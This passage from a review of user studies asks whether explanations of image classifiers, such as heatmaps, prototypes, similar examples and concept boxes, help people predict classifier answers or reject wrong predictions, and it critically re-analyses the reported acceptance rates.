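| The two classes look alike | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
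| The background suggested the wrong class | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label may itself be wrong | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All errors | 81% | 73% | 73% | 63% |

Only the drops for look-alike classes and background cues were statistically significant. Look-alike classes made up 112 of the 200 photographs in the second experiment and accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

The random options make that loss hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier mistakes a violin for a cello, and the other options are a teapot, a lizard, a bus and a mushroom. A worker can answer correctly by picking whatever looks most like a violin, without knowing anything about the classifier, so a heatmap can only distract them. An engineer already knows that violins resemble cellos and wants to know why the network confused this one. The experiment would have tested that better if the other options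 had also been stringed instruments.

The drop in accuracy on background errors is harder to explain by resemblance. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labeled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although it showed no curtain. A heatmap that marked the room should help with such an error, yet accuracy fell by about 20 points in both experiments. The second experiment included only 18 such photographs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

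Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing five heatmaps together may have hidden the benefit of a good one, or that the heatmaps may have interfered with each other. They also suggest that heatmap methods may work poorly on exactly the pictures the classifier gets wrong. Their results can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they do show that adding a page of heatmaps to an error report can leave ordinary users with a worse idea of what the classifier did.

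### Examples that make an error look reasonable

Explanations can also change how serious an error seems. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which a total of 349 people rated, on a five-point scale, how correctly a neural network had read handwritten digits. The researchers used the network's features to find similar digits in the training data, and also showed these to some participants. If the network read a sloppy 9 as a 4, for example, these participants might see training 4s that looked like it.

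In both experiments, participants who saw these examples rated the misclassifications as more correct. The examples did not change participants' ratings of correct classifications or their trust in the classifier. Trust fell once the classifier's error rate rose above 4%.

People may have raised their ratings because the examples made the error seem excusable. A person who sees three untidy 4s beside the untidy 9 may decide that anyone could have made the mistake, and an engineer who thinks so may not look for a fault. Alternatively, people may have raised their ratings because the examples helped them understand the error, by showing that the network had at least been consistent in treating this digit like the training digits it resembled. The rating scale can't distinguish these two interpretations, because "more correct" may mean "more likely to be the right digit" or "a more understandable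 mistake". *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), by two members of the team, notes that people in these digit studies still recognised the errors as incorrect. That favours the second interpretation, but only for digits that everybody can read.

In an experiment from the same paper, Ford and Keane asked 96 English speakers to judge classifications of familiar digits and of digits in Kannada, a southern Indian language the participants could not read. The participants saw three similar training examples each time. They took longer with the Kannada digits and had more trouble identifying right and wrong classifications. Everyone saw examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the examples helped or hurt.

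Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, then changed which examples people saw. The usual method picks the training digits of the predicted class that most resemble the digit in question. When the prediction is wrong, this selects the examples from the wrong class that make the prediction look most plausible. The new method picks digits that are typical of the predicted class. It averages the images in the class and chooses the training digits closest to that average in the regions that matter most for the class.

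Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 participants to see either the usual examples or typical ones. Those who saw the usual examples gave misclassified Kannada digits an average rating of 2.83, close to the middle of the scale, and those who saw typical examples gave them 2.49. The two groups rated correct classifications almost the same (4.35 and 4.33). Participants with typical examples also decided faster, in about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples. This experiment again had no group without examples.

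The same classifier error can look more or less acceptable depending on how the examples are chosen, and the best examples for noticing an error may be poor ones for explaining it. The typical examples are ranked by comparing training digits with the class average rather than with the digit being judged, so they give people something like a reference sheet for the class. The neighbours that make an error look more acceptable come closer to explaining why the network went wrong, which is what an engineer needs to know once someone has found the error.

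### Learning to predict a classifier

In the experiments so far, people saw explanations of the errors they were judging. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) instead tested whether people could learn a rule from explained pictures and apply it to new ones. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. A heatmap shown during a test could give away the answer without teaching anything, for example by always marking the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for the other.

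A total of 1,150 people took part. Each saw one of three pairs of classes:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict them.
- *Leaves from two plant families.* The researchers chose families that people cannot separate by the shape of the leaf, so participants had to notice details such as veins and edges.
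- *Kit foxes and red foxes.* An ordinary ImageNet classifier often confused the two, and half of the answers shown were again wrong.

The table shows accuracy relative to that of participants who saw no heatmaps. A score of 1.34 means predictions were right 34% more often. Bold marks statistically significant differences.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
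| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image in turn) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last test with huskies and wolves, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those who had studied only the answers. The gains for leaves were smaller. For foxes, no method helped, and participants' accuracy stayed between 50% and 63% in every group that saw a real heatmap.

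To look for a reason, Colin and colleagues scored each method on a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the class score drops. The scores did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful, so unfaithful heatmaps did not seem to be the cause. This doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant, because removal tests have problems of their own, as the MRI case study found. But a developer who improves a heatmap method's score on such a test can't assume that people will learn more from it.

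Colin and colleagues propose that the cause is the limit noted earlier, that heatmaps show where the evidence was but not what it was. People can guess the model's rule when a heatmap marks the snow behind a husky, but not when it marks the ears on both kinds of fox. In support, they found that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in many other ways. Still, the idea fits the earlier experiment with imaginary animals and Shen and Huang's results, where heatmaps did significant harm for classes that look alike.

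### A repeat with concepts

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this design with concept-based explanations and 465 participants. Its method finds the few features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It then looks for the region of the picture each feature depends on, and accepts a region only if blurring it switches the feature off. The study compared this method with ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that extract concepts from a network automatically. It used pictures of otters and beavers instead of leaves because the leaf pictures were no longer available.

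| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, the significant differences that Geng and colleagues report are between VisionLogic and two other methods, ACE and CRAFT. For foxes, participants again did no better with an explanation than without one.

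The pattern of Colin and colleagues' results therefore held up with a different type of explanation, but the fox result is weaker evidence because the task had evidently become much easier, which left less room for an explanation to help. People who saw no explanations correctly predicted 84% to 89% of the classifier's answers about foxes, compared with about 60% in the original experiment. The repeat also doesn't test whether telling people *what* the classifier used would solve the problem. Participants saw every concept as a box drawn on the picture, so these explanations, too, mainly showed where to look.

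The results for ACE and CRAFT suggest that concepts are not necessarily easier to learn from than heatmaps. With CRAFT, people's predictions for the biased husky classifier were 11% less accurate than with no explanation, although this difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps had brought the largest gains on this task in 2022.

### Choosing between two models

Most of these participants were lay people, but for *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with experience of machine learning and gave them two tasks that engineers face. In one, participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one of the models on wrongly labelled pictures, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 pictures with both models'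 answers, then said which model was more likely to be right about new pictures and which one a company should use at a station. In the other task, they predicted whether a model would change its answer after part of a picture was blurred.

Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested an artificial "oracle" heatmap, which they drew using simple rules to reveal as much as possible. In the task of choosing between the models, a person who knew the rules could get every answer from the heatmaps, but participants did not know the rules. Some participants saw heatmaps only on the examples they studied, and others also saw them on the test questions.

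| Heatmaps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

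No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each group had only five to seven people, so the study could have missed a useful effect, and even a rise from 68% to 80% was not significant. People shown the oracle heatmap, which contained every answer, reached only 76% because they had to work out how to read it and interpreted it in widely varying ways.

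Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models, and concluded that explanations made these descriptions more accurate. Their results support this only for the oracle heatmaps, and only when people compared the two models. Five of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps mentioned how the models treated cars, compared with one of the six without heatmaps and three of the 24 with real ones. In the blurring task, the most useful pattern was that a model that had predicted no bus or train did not change this prediction when the picture was blurred. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, but only four of the 12 with oracle heatmaps and three of the 24 with real ones did. One participant who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps wrote instead that the model looked for "streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

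That result is worrying for debugging, even though it comes from so few people. An engineer needs time to check an elaborate theory about streaks of colour, and meanwhile the simple pattern in the model's answers goes unnoticed.

### What the successful experiments have in common

The clearest successes involved a classifier that followed one rule, which the explanation could show by highlighting part of the picture. The husky classifier repeatedly used the background, so participants could form a theory from one picture and test it on the next. Background cues also caused some of the errors that Shen and Huang studied, but each photograph came with a new pair of classes. Workers saw no other answers from the classifier, so they could not learn that it linked bathrooms with shower curtains. This difference may explain why heatmaps helped people with one background shortcut and hurt them with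 a mixture of others.

The timing of the explanations may also matter. Colin and colleagues and Geng and colleagues removed them before the test, whereas Shen and Huang's workers saw heatmaps while they guessed. Im and colleagues tried both. Seven of the 18 people who had heatmaps only on the examples said they had compared new pictures with similar ones they had studied. Only one of the 18 who also had heatmaps on the questions said so, while others described reading each heatmap for an answer. In the choice between models, SmoothGrad users scored 80% with heatmaps only on the examples and 49% with heatmaps on the questions too. But Oracle users did slightly better with heatmaps on both, and the groups were tiny, so this needs a larger experiment.

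Explanations that show what patterns a network responds to, rather than where in the image it responds, have also had some success. With Wong and colleagues' sparse layer, people who saw pictures of a class's main features could often predict which photograph the network would prefer, even when its preference was wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of explanation on the fox task. Doing so would directly test Colin and colleagues' proposal.

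Experiments like these are slow to run. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how researchers have started to replace the human participants with language models, and warns that these models can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanations. When that happens, their success reveals little about what a person would learn.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports the most recent human experiment, a pilot with 33 people. Its bird classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part of the bird separately, so the evidence it credits to a wing can come only from the wing. Participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and picked the one they thought belonged to the bird's true species. Their choice matched the classifier's prediction 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 46.5% with the prototype network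 ProtoViT and 38.4% with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 25%. There was no group without explanations, and the paper reports no significance test for these figures.

Tomczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that faithful explanations make a classifier easier to anticipate. However, on the 50 trials where IsoPartFormer was wrong, participants picked the true species 30% of the time, and the published percentages imply that they picked the classifier's wrong answer about 46% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the corresponding figures were 32% and 28%. If the pattern holds in a larger study, the explanation that best conveyed the classifier's prediction also led more people to choose its wrong answers.

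## Experiments on telling right predictions from wrong ones

A person who can predict a classifier's answer still has to judge whether it is right. To test this judgment, researchers show participants an image, a prediction and an explanation, and ask them to accept or reject the prediction. The explanation is fixed, so participants cannot edit a concept in it or ask for reasons in words.

### Acceptance rates in HIVE

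Kim and colleagues ran the 19 HIVE studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 per study. In the agreement task, where people judge one prediction at a time, the researchers hid the class names and used mainly bird photographs, so people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants accepted 72% of the right bird predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet's prototypes, they accepted 73% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Participants therefore accepted right predictions about equally often with both methods, but rejected more of the wrong predictions with prototypes. On ImageNet photographs, they accepted 71% of right and 55% of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, and 66% and 64% with BagNet. In all of these studies, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation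 bias.

### What an acceptance is worth

These rates make it possible to work out how far someone can rely on a prediction that a person has accepted. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *a* the share of right predictions that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Then

share of accepted predictions that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, ProtoPNet's rates give

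(0.9 × 73.2%) / (0.9 × 73.2% + 0.1 × 53.6%) = 65.88 / 71.24 = 92.5%

The result with Grad-CAM is 90.7%, which is hardly better than accepting every prediction. The table shows the same calculation for all four methods on birds. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the photograph contains a patch like the prototype stored there, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a species.

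| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accepted predictions that are right, if the model is 90% accurate | Rejected predictions that are right, if the model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 92.2% | 83.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

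As the last column shows, most of the predictions that people reject are right, so discarding them would be wasteful. A specialist could re-examine them instead. Out of 1,000 ProtoPNet predictions, the specialist would check 288 and catch 46 of the 100 errors. Checking 288 predictions at random would catch about 29. With Grad-CAM, 281 checks would catch 33 errors, compared with 28 for random checks.

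The calculation assumes that people would accept predictions at the same rates from a model with this error rate, and they may not. Somebody who has just seen nine right predictions may stop looking closely and accept more of the wrong ones. The rates are also imprecise. Individual scores for wrong ProtoPNet predictions had a standard deviation of 36 points, so with 50 people, the 54% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Because of that alone, the 92.5% could be anywhere between roughly 91% and 94%.

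Participants valued the explanations more than these figures seem to justify. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Someone with the average high-risk answer would prefer an 80% accurate model with explanations to an 88% accurate one without. If the model with explanations were ProtoPNet, the predictions this person accepted would be right 84.5% of the time, so they would do better to accept every prediction from the other model.

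### Picking the right answer from four

In the distinction task, people choose among four predictions, each shown with an explanation, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model's own prediction was right, people found it 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree.

When the model was wrong, participants identified the right species only 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the experiment with prototypes. They also asked participants to pick the species the model had chosen, which participants did correctly for 54% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore carried some information about which species the model had chosen, but almost none about which species was in the photograph.

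On the second question, participants identified BagNet's answer only 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, even though BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most red. This was presumably because the four heatmaps looked alike. Telling participants the true class of an ImageNet photograph did not help either. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy on right predictions went from 51% to 49%.

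### Human and computed similarity

Participants in the prototype studies also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch of the photograph. If people see the same resemblance that the model calculates, their ratings should rise and fall with the model's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship with human ratings either.

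When Kim and colleagues asked participants to name the first step of a ProtoTree explanation that they disagreed with, they correctly judged whether the model's predictions were right 53% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Trouble reading the tree does not explain this result, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

Work by Tomczyk and colleagues suggests one reason for the mismatch. They covered each part of a bird with a flat colour and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained. A version of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer kept 84% of it, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the picture, where someone comparing two patches by eye cannot see it. HIVE tested the original networks, which mix information across the image differently, so the figure may not apply to them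 exactly.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE on several grounds:

- It covered only two prototype methods and one collection of photographs.
- It asked for ratings on fine scales, which different people use differently.
- It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the model actually responded to the background.
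- It hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although the model weighs all of them together.
- It judged explanations by whether people found the right species, when nothing suggested that they knew one species from another.

Their experiments addressed most of these points. They trained six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of animals from ImageNet, outlined the exact region that the model responded to, and replaced the ratings with simple choices. Workers found 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable as reasons for calling something a bird or a car, but judged only 35% of its matches to be similar. The figures for ProtoPNet were 66% and 40%, and no method had more than 43% of its matches judged similar. HIVE's finding about similarity therefore holds under a different design. The results also make it more specific by showing that a prototype can make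 sense on its own and still be matched to something that looks unlike it.

Davoodi and colleagues showed people ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches, with their relative scores and a number standing for each class. They asked which class the model had chosen, but not whether that choice was right. People answered correctly 96% of the time. They saw only images for which those ten matches were enough to reproduce the model's decision, and they could often answer by picking the number that appeared most. Still, the result suggests that HIVE's simplified display made ProtoPNet harder to follow than necessary. It does not suggest that people would have caught more errors with the full display, because when the model chooses a wrong class, that class also has high scores.

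Kim and colleagues acknowledge that HIVE is also limited by having no group without explanations. Because the class names were hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may have accepted two thirds of wrong predictions because a heatmap persuaded them, or because they tend to agree with computers anyway. Distinguishing between these causes requires an experiment that shows the class names.

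### Similar photographs and heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran such an experiment with 320 lay people. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Before each question they also read a short definition of the class and saw three typical photographs of it. One group got nothing more. The others saw one of the following:

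- a heatmap from Grad-CAM
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network's features rated most similar to the one in question

Half of the photographs came from all of ImageNet's classes, and half from its 120 dog breeds. The table gives acceptance rates for unaltered photographs.

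| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels accepted | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Map made without the classifier | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
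| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On ImageNet, people accepted wrong labels much less often than in HIVE, even without an explanation, because most people can recognize objects such as teapots. Showing similar photographs was the only addition that raised acceptance of right labels and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a percentage point each. For a 90% accurate model, this would raise the share of accepted labels that are right from 95.2% to 95.6%.

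On dog images, every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels. The three real explanations made people accept more right labels and more wrong ones, and the increase was larger for wrong labels with similar photographs and with Extremal Perturbation. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, seeing similar photographs would lower the share of accepted labels that are right from 92.1% to 91.4%. Only the group that saw the map made without the classifier accepted fewer wrong labels than the group with no explanation, and it also accepted fewer right labels.

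The reason is probably how Nguyen and colleagues chose the photographs. When the classifier called a bee eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. But when the classifier confuses two dog breeds, the three most similar dogs of the wrong breed look almost exactly like the dog it misclassified. The nearest examples in Ford and Keane's digit experiment hid errors in the same way.

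Errors that the classifier made with at least 80% confidence were the hardest to catch. People who saw only the label and confidence score rejected 26% of these errors on dog images. The rate was 19% with similar photographs and 15% with Extremal Perturbation.

Yet similar photographs gave the best overall result on dogs. After Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their figures to match the real mix of easy and hard pictures, the group with similar photographs reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for a simple automatic rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence. In 71% of the real mix, the classifier labels the dog correctly with high confidence. People accepted 97% of these labels with similar photographs but only 87% without them, a difference that adds 7.7 points to the overall score. Someone comparing explanations by overall accuracy alone would therefore have chosen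 one that made people worse at catching errors.

The researchers also tested images that they had altered almost imperceptibly to make the classifier fail. On ImageNet, similar photographs again helped people reject the wrong labels. On dogs, people did best with no explanation. Across altered and unaltered dog pictures together, participants shown similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation explanations were significantly less accurate (57% in both groups) than those who saw only the label and confidence score (62%).

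Knowing how the explanations work did not seem to help. In a separate test, 11 doctoral students and postdocs in machine learning and computer vision judged 30 ImageNet pictures each. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 77% of the time. Lay people had scored 73% with Grad-CAM and 76% with similar photographs. The expert groups were very small, and no expert group worked without an explanation. Unlike doctors reading scans, these participants were experts on classifiers rather than on what the pictures showed.

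### Matched image patches

A similar photograph leaves open which part of it matters. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, therefore marked the matching parts. They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that work in three steps:

1. Find the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one as a whole.
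2. Put these 50 in a new order by comparing only five pairs of patches, such as one bird's head with another's.
3. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The explanation shows up to five of these photographs, with coloured boxes around the patches that the classifier compared. These models are interpretable by design. The study had 709 lay participants, about 60 for each method and collection. The paper's appendix gives separate results for right and wrong predictions.

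| What participants saw | Birds, right accepted | Birds, wrong accepted | ImageNet, right accepted | ImageNet, wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 89.8% | 58.8% | 92.1% | 29.7% |
| Similar photographs, matched as a whole | 96.3% | 66.8% | 94.5% | 43.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.9% | 64.6% | 94.7% | 40.2% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 84.9% | 49.7% | 93.6% | 36.9% |
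| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 61.2% | 96.0% | 41.3% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 86.0% | 46.6% | 94.7% | 40.2% |

For bird photographs, showing the boxes made people about 15 points less likely to accept wrong predictions and 7 or 8 points less likely to accept right ones. This comparison is the most informative because it changes only the boxes, keeping the same classifier and type of photographs. For a 90% accurate model, CHM-Corr's boxes would raise the share of accepted predictions that are right from 93.2% to 94.3%.

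Nguyen and colleagues (2022) suggest that people became suspicious when a box fell on the background or on an uninformative patch. That reaction is sensible, but it also explains why people rejected some right predictions, because a classifier can name the right bird for a poor reason. People also tended to reject right predictions when the photograph hid a feature they were looking for, such as the stripes on a sparrow's belly.

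On birds, people shown matched patches rejected 50% to 53% of errors, and people shown no explanation rejected 41%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because each group judged a different classifier's predictions, and the ordinary network, which the no-explanation group judged, made many more confident mistakes. Its confidence was at least 75% in 354 of the 900 trials in which it was wrong, while CHM-Corr's was that high in 53 of 885. All participants saw the confidence score, and a high score makes an error hard to reject.

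Comparing errors of similar confidence removes nearly all of the difference. Between 35% and 75% confidence, people with no explanation rejected 49% of errors, and those with matched patches rejected 51% (CHM-Corr) or 47% (EMD-Corr). If the no-explanation group had seen errors with the same spread of confidence levels as CHM-Corr's, they would have rejected about 52% overall, compared with 53% for CHM-Corr. This adjustment is rough because the classifiers calculate confidence in different ways, but it suggests that the boxes mainly undid the harm done by similar photographs, and that people with no explanation caught comparable errors about as well as those with matched patches. Matched patches may have helped with right predictions in the same confidence range, since people accepted 78% of them with CHM-Corr and 64% with no explanation.

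On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation caught far more errors than any other group. The change of classifier affects that comparison too. The 2021 experiment, which used one classifier throughout, found a small benefit from similar photographs on ImageNet. The two results are hard to reconcile unless one classifier's errors were easier to see than another's.

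Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also let the classifier decide when it was confident and had people judge only the remaining images. On ImageNet, this improved accuracy over the classifier alone by 2.5 percentage points when people saw no explanation, 2.5 with CHM-Corr and 2.1 with EMD-Corr. On bird images, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +0.8 points. The ImageNet gain therefore came from having people judge the uncertain cases, and explanations did not measurably add to it.

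### Newer prototype methods

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) fits prototypes to an already trained network. It recombines the network's features so that each responds to one visual pattern as far as possible, then adjusts the final layer to undo the change, so every prediction stays the same. To explain a prediction, it takes the features that contributed most and shows training images that strongly activate each one, with the relevant region boxed.

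In the user study, 60 people per dataset answered 20 questions each, in a format like HIVE's agreement task. On ImageNet, they accepted 64% of right predictions and 55% of wrong ones. On birds, they accepted 61% of right predictions and 71% of wrong ones. At the bird rates, if the model were 90% accurate, only about 89% of the predictions people accepted would be right, which is slightly worse than accepting every prediction.

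InfoDisent, another recent prototype method in the same comparison, did better. With it, people accepted 81% of right and 57% of wrong predictions on birds, and 60% of right and 45% of wrong predictions on ImageNet. Its bird results are close to ProtoPNet's in HIVE, so the newer designs had not made errors noticeably easier to spot. Borycki and colleagues note that people had trouble recognising wrong predictions, as in earlier studies. These comparisons are between experiments with different people and pictures, and EPIC's results are compared only with guessing, not with a group that saw no explanation.

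*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for training photographs by using an image generator to create prototypes, which are pictures that strongly activate one of the network's features. This could be useful for a hospital's classifier, for instance, if patients' images have to stay private.

Participants in ProDG's user study rated how similar and how coherent the prototypes looked, and chose between explanations. They did not accept or reject predictions, so the study doesn't change the finding about wrong ones. In one task on ImageNet, they picked the explanation that fitted the picture 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper compares this with 57% for EPIC, but the tasks were not equally hard. EPIC's participants had to separate the model's two most likely classes, while the alternative in ProDG's study came from classes chosen at random.

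The pilot of IsoPartFormer by Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether people could identify the correct species. Participants did so 43% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40% with Grad-CAM and 39% with ProtoViT. IsoPartFormer's small lead over Grad-CAM came from photographs that the model had classified correctly, where the figures were 57% and 49%. Participants' confidence also better indicated whether they were right with IsoPartFormer, averaging 2.95 for correct choices and 2.32 for wrong ones, compared with 2.70 and 2.34 for Grad-CAM. A supervisor could use that difference by passing low-confidence choices to someone else, but with only 33 participants, the result may not hold up in a larger study.

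## Experiments with explanations that people can check or change

The explanations in the last section rarely let people check whether a label was right. Someone who cannot tell two bird species apart may see which part of a photograph a classifier relied on and still not know which species it shows. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why explanations seldom improve decisions.

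### The verification hypothesis

Fok and Weld ask when a person and a model together make better decisions than either would alone. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the model's answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another path may exist even if the drawn line crosses a wall.

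A person who can verify every answer gains even from a poor model. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the person solves the remaining cases with probability *h*, then

accuracy of the pair = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

In Fok and Weld's example, an image classifier with 1,000 classes is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

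Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which often doesn't show whether that answer is right. A wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation, and people may reject a right answer because its explanation is bad. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, but they think faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging.

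As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 cases, and they could not credit it with making the person and model together perform better than either alone in any of these. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair outperformed both. The pattern had no exceptions, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. The five successes also involved mazes and questions about text. The image studies, including HIVE and the 2021 experiment with heatmaps and similar photographs, were all among the 24, so the comparison can't show that a verifiable explanation of an image label would succeed.

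If the hypothesis is right, heatmaps should rarely help, because they can reveal only gross faults, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Concepts should help more if people can check them, for example by seeing whether an animal's chest is striped and knowing which species has a striped chest. Written reasons should help when they refer to something the reader can check. A reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't check a sentence about a picture they cannot see.

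### Two sparrows and six concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether concepts help people decide. Participants judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow, the pair from the worked example earlier. Of the model's six concepts, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides counted towards Le Conte's, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest counted towards Savannah. The researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird.

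Each of the 342 participants classified ten birds without learning whether they were right. The model was right about eight of the ten. There were four levels of support:

- no support
- the model's label
- the label and six boxes, coloured blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others
- the same label and boxes, with the option of clicking a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the label changed

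This task favours verification. When the researchers gave the model's final step the labelled concept values, it named all 59 test birds correctly, so the model's errors came from detecting concepts wrongly. Because there are only two species, anyone who recognises a wrong label also knows the right one, and a person who verified every label correctly would score 100%.

| Support | All ten birds | The eight birds the model got right | The two birds the model got wrong |
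|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report only the last of the four figures for wrong predictions in their text. The other three are calculated from the first two columns, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

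Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better overall than the group without support, but the label-only group did not. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another. Accepting every label would have given a score of 80%, and Bogani and colleagues did not test whether the scores of 82% and 83% were reliably higher.

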